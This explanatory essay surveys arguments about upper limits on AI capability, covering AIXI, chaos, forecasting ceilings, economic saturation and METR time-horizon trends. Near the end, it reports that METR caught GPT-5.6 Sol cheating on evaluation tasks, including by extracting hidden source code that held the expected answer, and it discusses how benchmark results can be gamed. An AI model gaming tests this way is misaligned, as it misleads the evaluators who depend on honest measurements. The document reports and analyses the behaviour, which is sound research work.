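Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues used complexity theory to argue for a much lower limit in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim that no one can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on data. Their argument gives an imaginary engineer ideal conditions, including any learning method she likes and access to whatever examples of human behaviour she wants. It then relies on these premises:

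1. One can describe human behaviour as a probability distribution over pairs of situations and responses.
2. The engineer draws examples from that distribution and has to produce, in a feasible amount of time, a program of limited size.
3. The program succeeds if its responses are human-like noticeably more often than chance would make them, which is a low standard.
4. No efficient algorithm solves the hardest problems in NP, even if it may make random choices.

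The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. The problem is to decide, from a source of examples, whether some short program fits them perfectly or no program of limited size does noticeably better than chance. If the engineer had an efficient learning method that always worked, she could solve this problem by running the method and testing the program it produced. If that program beat chance, she would know that some short program fits the examples perfectly. Under the fourth premise, she cannot solve such problems efficiently, so the learning method cannot exist.

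Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in this argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The proof shows that no method can learn efficiently from every possible distribution, but building human-like AI requires learning from only one, the distribution that people produce. To repair the proof, van Rooij and her colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. They would also have to account for the *inductive bias* of real learning methods, which is each method's tendency to find some patterns more easily than others.

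Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. The proof does not depend on the behaviour being human, so the same reasoning would rule out learning to play chess from records of games, which neural networks already do. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but even a successful proof would cover only human-like behaviour that comes from training on examples. Stockfish plays chess better than any human without thinking like one, and an AI might surpass people at research in the same way.

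### A theoretical maximum for intelligence

Some researchers try to describe the most intelligent system possible and work downwards from there. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of Genewein's co-authors, proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that makes this precise. An agent's score is its average reward over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

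The sum runs over every computable task μ, where a task includes the agent's surroundings. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in that task, on a scale from zero to one. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 20-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

*AIXI*, an agent that Hutter defined mathematically, gets the highest possible score, but nobody can build it. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. It then compares all possible plans, including their responses to later observations, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. It explores when it expects the information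 to increase its total reward. Other agents can beat AIXI at a particular task, but none can have a higher average score across all tasks.

AIXI is uncomputable, which makes it less attainable than perfect chess. Shannon's procedure for chess would finish given enough time and matter. AIXI would have to consider programs that may never produce an output, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no method can identify all of them. Programmers can write algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the simplest versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

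Forecasters can therefore approach superintelligence by extending trends in today's systems, though later systems may work quite differently, or by starting from a theoretical upper limit. AIXI provides such a limit because no system can exceed its Legg-Hutter score. In seven-piece chess endings, programs have already reached the upper limit, which is perfect play. For general intelligence, nobody can measure how far away the limit is. The Legg-Hutter score is uncomputable, so nobody can calculate an exact score for AIXI, a human being or GPT-6 Astra. Modellers who need a figure for the remaining distance must get it another way.

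Another problem with the measure is that K(μ) depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists often ignore, but that amount can be large enough to change which agents score higher. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, with a suitably chosen language, any computable agent can score close to the maximum or close to the minimum. So the claim that one real system is more intelligent than another may depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

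AIXI also cannot reason about a world that contains itself or another agent like it, because it considers only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory to agents that are part of their own world. They also mention the objection that average performance across all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in this one. A language model could have a poor Legg-Hutter score and still do well on the tasks people care about.

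### Predictions that no intelligence can make

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such an intelligence, including the future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains why even an AI with unlimited memory and computing power could not do what Laplace described.

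One argument for physical limits on prediction concerns *chaotic systems*, such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the useful forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty days. Another twenty days requires another thousandfold improvement, and accuracy can't improve indefinitely. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids exact knowledge of both a particle's position and its momentum, and in a chaotic system that tiny uncertainty can grow until it affects visible events.

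Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages give better predictions. This is a practical limit. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its AI model GenCast had produced better forecasts than the leading conventional system up to 15 days ahead. Further out, there is a limit in principle that no increase in intelligence would remove.

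Chaos still leaves much that an intelligent system could predict. Forecasters can say how often it rains in Paris in spring, even though they can't say whether it will rain there on a particular date next spring. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so statistical forecasts fail too. They suspect that chaos in the brain also makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, but acknowledge that the question is still open.

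An agent can also influence a system it cannot predict. Nobody can predict the exact path of every air molecule in a house, but a thermostat can keep the house warm. A superintelligence that could not forecast a chaotic process might still prevent it, protect things from it or correct its effects as they appeared.

### Would any of this prevent a cure for ageing?

Genewein and colleagues say that the fundamental limits do not easily allow predictions about whether a superintelligence could achieve particular feats, such as curing ageing, simulating a complete human brain or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. A treatment for ageing, for example, would not have to send signals faster than light or solve every case of an NP problem. Chaos may make it impossible to predict when a particular cell will fail, but doctors could perhaps repair cells without knowing that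 in advance. None of this shows that a cure exists, because whether anyone could safely make the necessary changes to the body is a question for biology.

Another item on Genewein and colleagues' list is that experiments take place in real time unless a computer can simulate them accurately enough. They name living organisms among the systems that may be too complex for that. A superintelligence might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would have to wait 70 years to show directly that it keeps 50-year-olds healthy until they are 120. The wait could be shorter if researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the result.

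## Could more intelligence stop paying off a little above human level?

Physics and mathematics allow AI to become far more capable than people, but that might matter less than it seems, for two reasons. In some skills, people may already be close to the best anyone could do, because the rest depends on chance. Better thinking might also achieve little without more machines, materials and workers to carry out the plans. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an AI might transform the economy even if it never forecasts elections better than people do.

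### Skill and chance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people are near the limit in forecasting and persuasion. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) sums up their general view as AI being more like electricity than a separate species. They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but expect this to happen in few real-world tasks. They say much of the error in forecasting and persuasion is *irreducible*, meaning that it comes from chance in the events themselves and no amount of skill would remove it. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

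A formula shows what irreducible error means in forecasting. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, her expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can bring (p − q)² down to zero by giving the right probability, but q(1 − q) stays the same whatever she says. Suppose the true chance is 70 percent and she says 60. Her expected score is 0.22, and even a perfect forecaster's is 0.21, so correcting her error of ten percentage points would improve her expected score by only about 5 percent.

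However, the "true chance" in this formula depends on what a forecaster can know. Suppose a more intelligent forecaster finds a way to split those 70 percent events into two equal groups, with chances of 90 percent and 50 percent. The average of q(1 − q) then falls from 0.21 to 0.17, because some of what had looked like chance was ignorance. So Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that people's forecasts contain a lot of error and also give reasons to think that a more intelligent forecaster couldn't sort events more finely.

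Sotala had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). An early draft of the paper quotes at length the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who had argued that uncertainty builds up as one looks further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps. Because good decisions depend on predictions, he concluded that intelligence must have a limit too. Sotala accepts that predictions have limits, as in chaotic systems, but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

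Biology limits human intelligence for reasons unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. Sotala mentions the width of the birth canal, the energy a brain consumes, the slowness of nerve signals and the growing share of the brain that goes to wiring as brains get larger. It would be a coincidence if these constraints had stopped human intelligence just at the point where more of it would no longer help. He also points out that a field can become more predictable when the people in it learn more. Weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork until meteorological theory gave them a better basis for their predictions, although the atmosphere was as chaotic as before.

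Political forecasting offers evidence for both sides. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' long-term forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of people who read the newspapers. In a passage that the early draft quotes, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that the experts failed because history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead. Tetlock then ran tournaments on questions with much nearer deadlines. Some participants, known as *superforecasters*, were more accurate 300 days before an event than the others were at 100 days. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information. Ordinary forecasters had therefore been well below the limit at shorter ranges, but long-range political forecasting may still be as hopeless as Kahneman and Klein thought.

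Sotala wrote before large language models existed in their present form, and his argument only shows that the human level is nothing special in general. People may still be at the limit in particular skills. For example, any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could do better. Finding out whether forecasting is more like noughts and crosses or chess requires studying forecasting itself.

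### How much room is left in forecasting?

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to estimate how much better forecasters could get. The best AI forecasters are now close to the best people. Alexander thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best people and a 30 percent chance that it will plateau at or slightly above human level. He expects to know which within a year or two.

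The case for a plateau starts with a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues that compared simple statistical models with prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. The markets' errors were only 3 percent smaller than the models' for American football games and 6 percent smaller for films' box-office takings. Daniel Reeves now suggests that the simple models may have captured most of what anyone could have predicted.

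Alexander thinks these percentages make the markets look worse than they were. Adding both teams' records to a football model that used only which team was at home improved it by 0.8 points, and the market did another 0.4 points better. The market's advantage was half as large as the benefit of knowing who was playing and how good they were. In the film comparison, the market had to improve on a simple model that already used how many screens would show each film and how many people had searched for it on Google, which was enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

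Football is also a hard case because leagues work to keep games uncertain, with salary caps and rules that give weak teams the first choice of new players. Goel, Reeves and colleagues anticipated this objection. They repeated the comparison using only games between a winning team and a losing one, 37 percent of the total. The best market's error was 13.0 points and that of the model based on past results was 13.5, so the gap was still small. Alexander isn't convinced, and his best evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly about world affairs. Its professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50 percent by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. Some of the difference must come from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. But applying football's limit to geopolitics would set it below what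 people already achieve.

Alexander then guesses at the upper limit on a rough scale based on Metaculus results. An average person scores 0, the best AI forecasting system 30, and professional superforecasters 35. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50, and a perfect score is about 100. He asks how high AI would score if it improved on the best people by about as much as each of three past advances, which he calls anchors. To show what each score means, he estimates the average probability that an AI with that score would give to events that will happen but that a prediction market prices at 50 percent.

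| If AI's advance over the best people matched the advance of ... | Highest score | Average probability for an event that will happen |
|---|---|---|
| prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess engines over human champions | 85 | 62% |

On questions the market prices at 50 percent, an AI that gives the actual outcome an average probability of 54 percent can have a large advantage. Suppose the AI's probabilities are accurate, so that events it puts at 64 percent happen 64 percent of the time. It could reach that average by giving half the questions a 64 percent chance and the other half a 36 percent chance. Betting on each question at the market price would then earn an average profit of 28 percent of the stake, at least until the AI's bets moved the price. For an average of 62 percent, the chances would be about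 74 and 26 percent, and the profit would be 48 percent.

The scores are much less solid. Alexander says he guessed some of the reference points with rough arithmetic and relied increasingly on AI to do it. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which he describes as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. A score of 50 puts the team 15 points ahead of the professionals, and adding another 15 gives the limit of 65 in the table. If the score were 40, the lead would shrink to five points and the limit would fall to 45. The chess anchor adds three times the team's lead, so it would give about 55 instead of 85.

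Even with perfect data, the anchors would only measure how far earlier advances went, and those advances may not have stopped at a limit. AI forecasters themselves would provide better evidence. One system may stop improving because of its method, but if several systems that work in quite different ways all stop at about the same score on the same questions, randomness in the events is a more likely explanation.

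### What handicaps show in chess

Ordinary matches can hardly measure how far chess engines are ahead of people, but a handicap makes the contest close again. The engine starts without one or more pawns, and the size of the handicap it can overcome shows how much better it is. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back in front when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997. The figure has since reached 2.4 pawns, an average gain of about half a pawn a decade. Progress towards the third pawn has been a bit slower than towards the earlier ones, though Alexander thinks it is too soon to call this a plateau.

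After centuries of study, strong chess players were still at least 2.4 pawns short of perfect play. Alexander rounds this up to three, which he estimates is about three times the difference between a world champion and an average grandmaster. Perfect play may not be much better than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable gave him an estimate of three to five pawns, which would mean engines have already covered between half and four-fifths of the distance from grandmasters to perfection. This is weak evidence, because he couldn't follow the model's explanation and admits that he knows nothing about chess.

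Some readers of a draft of the essay objected that chess suits AI unusually well, because a program can learn from millions of games against itself. Alexander replied that this affects how easily AI can approach perfect play, whereas he was asking how far people are from it. He is right about that, but the comparison has another weakness. Chess has no dice or hidden information, so players fall short of perfection only because of their thinking, while forecasters fall short partly because of chance, and we don't know how large that part is. So people could be three pawns below the limit in chess but very near the limit in forecasting.

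### Persuasion

The limit in persuasion is harder to estimate, because nobody can say what a perfect persuader would achieve. A direct comparison could still show that people are well below it. Suppose an AI and a group of professional canvassers asked similar people to give to the same charity, and the AI raised three times as much. The canvassers would then have raised at most a third of what was possible, and perhaps much less, since the AI might also be below the limit. We would learn less from a tie, because both might be at the limit or the AI might not yet be any better than the canvassers.

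Knowing the listener helps a persuader, which is one reason to expect some room for improvement above the human level. Sotala cites research in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends did. He thinks a more sophisticated system could probably predict more from the same data. But an AI could know what someone is like and still be unable to change their mind.

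Even a large lead in fundraising would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and many people are glad to have donated even though it costs them money. Talking someone into handing over a bank password would be much closer to what they had in mind, and the limit may be lower there because the listener has good reasons to resist. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that evidence will falsify their claims about both forecasting and persuasion. This has not happened yet in forecasting, where the best AI system is still five points behind the professionals on Alexander's scale.

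### When everything else is scarce

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, published by the Brookings Institution, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that the returns to intelligence level off because even an AI that thinks far better than people needs something to act with. They divide production into a physical part, which changes things in the world using arms, excavators, classrooms and trucks, and an intelligence part, which decides how to use them. For example, a school with perfect teaching materials still needs teachers who can manage a class, and once the materials are very good, improving them further adds little.

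Kording and Marinescu express this with a formula that economists often use for combining two inputs. If P is physical input and I is intelligence, output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of the physical input, and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, the two are *complements*, which means that each is of limited use without enough of the other. The main version of the model has τ = 0.20 and ρ = −0.67. Suppose that both inputs start at 1, which makes output 1 as well, and that only intelligence grows:

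| Intelligence | Physical input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.4 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 11.0 |

The first doubling of intelligence raises output by about 70 percent, but the last tenfold increase in the table raises it by only about 20 percent. Because ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows, so output eventually depends only on the physical input. Each addition of AI may also add less intelligence than the last. In the main version of the model, doubling the amount of AI multiplies intelligence by about 1.9 once machines do all the intellectual work.

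An economy can therefore reach this limit while AI continues to improve, so Kording and Marinescu's argument gives no reason to expect test scores to level off. The limit also doesn't have to be close to current output. In this example, output could still grow elevenfold, which would take about 120 years at 2 percent annual growth.

The elevenfold figure depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu chose τ for illustration. They took ρ from estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other in American factories, because no direct estimate exists for intelligence and physical inputs. They also tried values of ρ from −1 to −0.1. In the example above, with τ still at 0.20, the limit on output is 5 when ρ is −1 and nearly 10 million when it is −0.1. If ρ is above zero, there is no limit. With a thousand times as much intelligence, output would be 5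 when ρ is −1, about 160 when it is −0.1, and nearly 490 when it is 0.25.

Kording and Marinescu support their choice with economic history. Computers improved very rapidly, yet information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. A study of Danish workers found that those who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and American users reported saving 5.4 percent. But these savings could also be small because the chatbots of that time weren't very intelligent, or because people hadn't yet learned to use them well. The evidence from computers covers decades and is stronger, though a computer of the 1990s could do only a small part of what counts as intelligence in the model.

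They also look at whether more intelligent people achieve more. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises, and a study of gifted children turned away two future Nobel prize winners because their test scores were too low. Sotala cites contrary evidence from a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. About 1 percent of the general population holds a patent. Within the most able 1 percent, the figure was 3.8 percent for the bottom quarter and 7.5 percent for the top quarter, and it rose to 19 percent in a group selected as one in 10,000. Patents are probably the better guide, because pay also depends on luck and career choice. Both sets of figures come from within the human range, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

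The number ρ also determines what happens to wages. If the amount of AI stays fixed while machines take over more and more intellectual tasks, wages in the main version of the model rise and then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. When intelligence can easily replace physical inputs, wages may fall during automation but can later grow without limit.

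### Could AI expand the physical inputs too?

The returns to intelligence level off in the table because the physical input stays fixed. If that input doubles once intelligence has reached 1,000, output rises from 10.4 to about 20, because the physical input had been limiting it. A critic of the saturation argument can therefore say that a very capable AI would spend much of its effort designing and running better robots and factories, which would raise the limit as fast as AI could build them.

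It is hard to say how fast that would be. Kording and Marinescu report that the US stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. At that rate it doubles in about 21 years. If robots that build more robots raised the rate to 20 percent, it would double in less than four. Past robot prices give little sign of this. An industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. The price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months, so it falls by the same proportion in about 14 months as robot prices did in 30 years. But people designed and programmed those robots, and a robot with much better software could be worth buying even if the hardware never became cheaper.

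Kording and Marinescu accept that robots might one day replace people in most physical work. They say one could then relabel the model so that it divides the economy into tasks for machines and tasks that only people can do, or that only people can do cheaply or legally. Those human tasks would then hold back output as physical inputs do now. If no such tasks remained, human labour would no longer limit production, and wages in the model would fall to zero. They consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and governments could make them more so, though both of these practical limits could change.

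## Can an upper limit be read from the trend so far?

If AI is approaching an upper limit, measured progress should slow before AI reaches it, so many forecasters look for a slowdown in the data so far. But growth towards a distant limit looks almost the same as growth without one, and people can easily mistake the limits of a test for the limits of AI.

### Why early growth hides the limit

A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that levels off at an upper limit L, has the formula

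x(t) = L / (1 + (L/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

Here x₀ is the starting value, t is time, and r is the rate at which x would grow without a limit. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and would double every period if nothing held it back:

| Periods | Limit of 100 | Limit of 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

One limit is ten times the other, but after three periods the values differ by only about 6 percent. Even perfect measurements might not be enough to identify the limit at that stage, because the forecaster doesn't know the growth rate in advance. A quantity that grows by 96 percent each period, with no limit, also reaches 7.5 after three periods.

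Now suppose each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two. The forecaster would have to wait until the curve was at half the level that unlimited growth would have produced. A curve that starts far below its limit reaches that point about halfway to the limit, after 6.7 periods if the limit is 100 and ten if it is 1,000. The halfway point is the curve's *inflection point*, where the amount added per period stops rising and starts to fall. Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, but not errors that all the measurements share.

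Forecasters in other fields have faced this problem too. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States. The curve closely matched the censuses since 1790 and levelled off at about 197 million. The population passed that figure in the late 1960s and is now well over 300 million.

Epidemics have produced errors in the other direction. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that, without further intervention, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January, including unreported ones. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 29,000 reported cases. Help arrived and people changed their behaviour, so the estimate wasn't strictly wrong, but forecasters could not tell from the trend alone how soon that would happen. Mario Castro and colleagues found the same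 difficulty with Spanish data during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could not tell when the peak would come even after new infections had visibly slowed, and the problem remained when they used artificial data without errors.

The geologist M. King Hubbert did better in 1956, when he predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 if the country had 200 billion barrels of recoverable oil. It peaked in 1970. Hubbert took his limit from estimates of how much oil was in the ground, not from the production curve. But his limit covered only oil that companies could extract with the methods of his time. Drillers later learned to get oil out of shale, and in 2018 production passed the 1970 record.

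### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known trend in AI capability, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. The shortest take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
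2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an estimate.
3. An AI model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. This is a logistic curve too, but it describes success on tasks of different lengths and not progress over time.

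A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, since the tasks come from a few technical fields. The contractors who were timed were new to each project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the work. The advantage of the measure is that it has no built-in maximum, whereas a percentage stops at 100.

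In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

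Most of the intervals run from about half the estimate to about double it, so a difference of 6 percent, like the one after three periods in the example, would be too small to detect. But the rise from 3.5 to 320 minutes is far too large to be an error, so the data show strong growth but not where it might stop.

They also leave the speed of growth uncertain. The horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. At those rates, it grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. A year after Claude Opus 4.5, the best model would have a horizon of 19 hours at the slowest rate and 92 hours at the fastest. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, since the previous, smaller set gave a doubling time of 165 days from 2023.

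### How solid is the trend?

A main author of the original study wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise these measurements are. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that the original set had only 14 tasks in that range. A company could raise its results a lot by training its models on a few similar tasks.

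In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, then tested how much other choices affected the estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded the tasks it had published. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the gap only reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

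In another test, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and to fit those failures the curve had to slope gently, which stretched it towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve could drop more steeply.

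The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for contractors who had tried a task and failed. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, the whole line shifts upwards without changing slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave harder tasks to better contractors. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

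Equal multiples of human time also may not be equal steps for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard the tasks are for AI from the results of 26 systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so the measure may account for part of the apparent acceleration and could also produce a later slowdown.

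### An S-curve for the same data

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit a plateau as well as they fit continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a logistic curve:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date and γ is the upper limit, while δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and timing. They estimated the inflection point as 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. A logistic curve is at half its limit at that point, and the best models of the time had horizons of about 100 minutes in their data, which implies an upper limit of roughly three and a half hours.

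METR had also tried a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future. METR measures errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent error counts equally for every model, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. A 10 percent error is about 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and half a minute for GPT-4, so after squaring, the newer model's error counts about a thousand times as much. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. METR objects that when growth hasn't visibly slowed, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", the levels at which the curve flattens out.

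Ge and colleagues also built a model with a reason for the slowdown. They separated the basic ability of a language model from the effect of training it to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The basic ability b and the reasoning ability r each follow a logistic curve. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes, and r counts only for models trained to reason. The inflection point for basic ability was 21 November 2024, and the one for reasoning was 6 June 2026, after the paper was written.

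The product of several S-curves can look like steady exponential growth. If capability is the product of three technologies that each double every year, it grows eightfold a year. Growth falls to fourfold a year when one technology levels off, falls to twofold when a second does, and stops when the third does. Growth can continue if researchers keep inventing new technologies. Ge and colleagues conclude that the exponential trend will end unless breakthroughs as large as reasoning keep arriving.

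Measurements of newer models soon cast doubt on the simple S-curve's limit. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks, nearly an hour and a half above the implied limit. Ge and colleagues' data did not include that model, and its interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, still included the limit. Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to reconcile with the curve. METR measured it on the newer tasks, which had raised the horizons of most of the recent models, so the implied limit on those tasks would be a little over five hours. The model's horizon was 12 hours, or about seven hours without the published tasks. The simple S-curve had by far the smallest squared error of all the curves in the paper, but within weeks its limit seemed to be wrong.

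The two-part model is much harder to judge, because its forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only after that. By then METR could hardly measure the best models. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how one counts those attempts:

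| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not call any of these figures robust. Someone could report a plateau since Opus 4.6 by choosing the lowest figure, or explosive growth by choosing the highest.

In November METR added much longer tasks and some that require more judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR's own post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as harder to measure than before. This is evidence against a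 plateau in mid-2026, at least for tasks that a program can mark.

The results were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the trend with OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle there with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than METR's chart would suggest. Four months at one company is a short record, but AI capability may be growing exponentially on tidy tasks and much more slowly on ordinary work.

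Ge and colleagues present their main claim as an alternative to METR's forecast and consider both plausible. Even continued exponential growth would not refute their claim, since they could say that another breakthrough had arrived. Testing it would require stating in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

Growth could also slow even if capability has no upper limit. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the fast recent growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model to repeat whatever led to correct answers. Companies had used little computing power for it at first and could increase the amount quickly. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing power and can no longer grow faster than the total supply. The curve would bend, but capability could keep rising for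 decades afterwards.

### When the test is the limit

In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for just five of those, and none took longer than 30 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model passes nearly all the long tasks, there is little data to show where its success rate would fall to half, so its estimated time horizon can jump to hundreds of hours.

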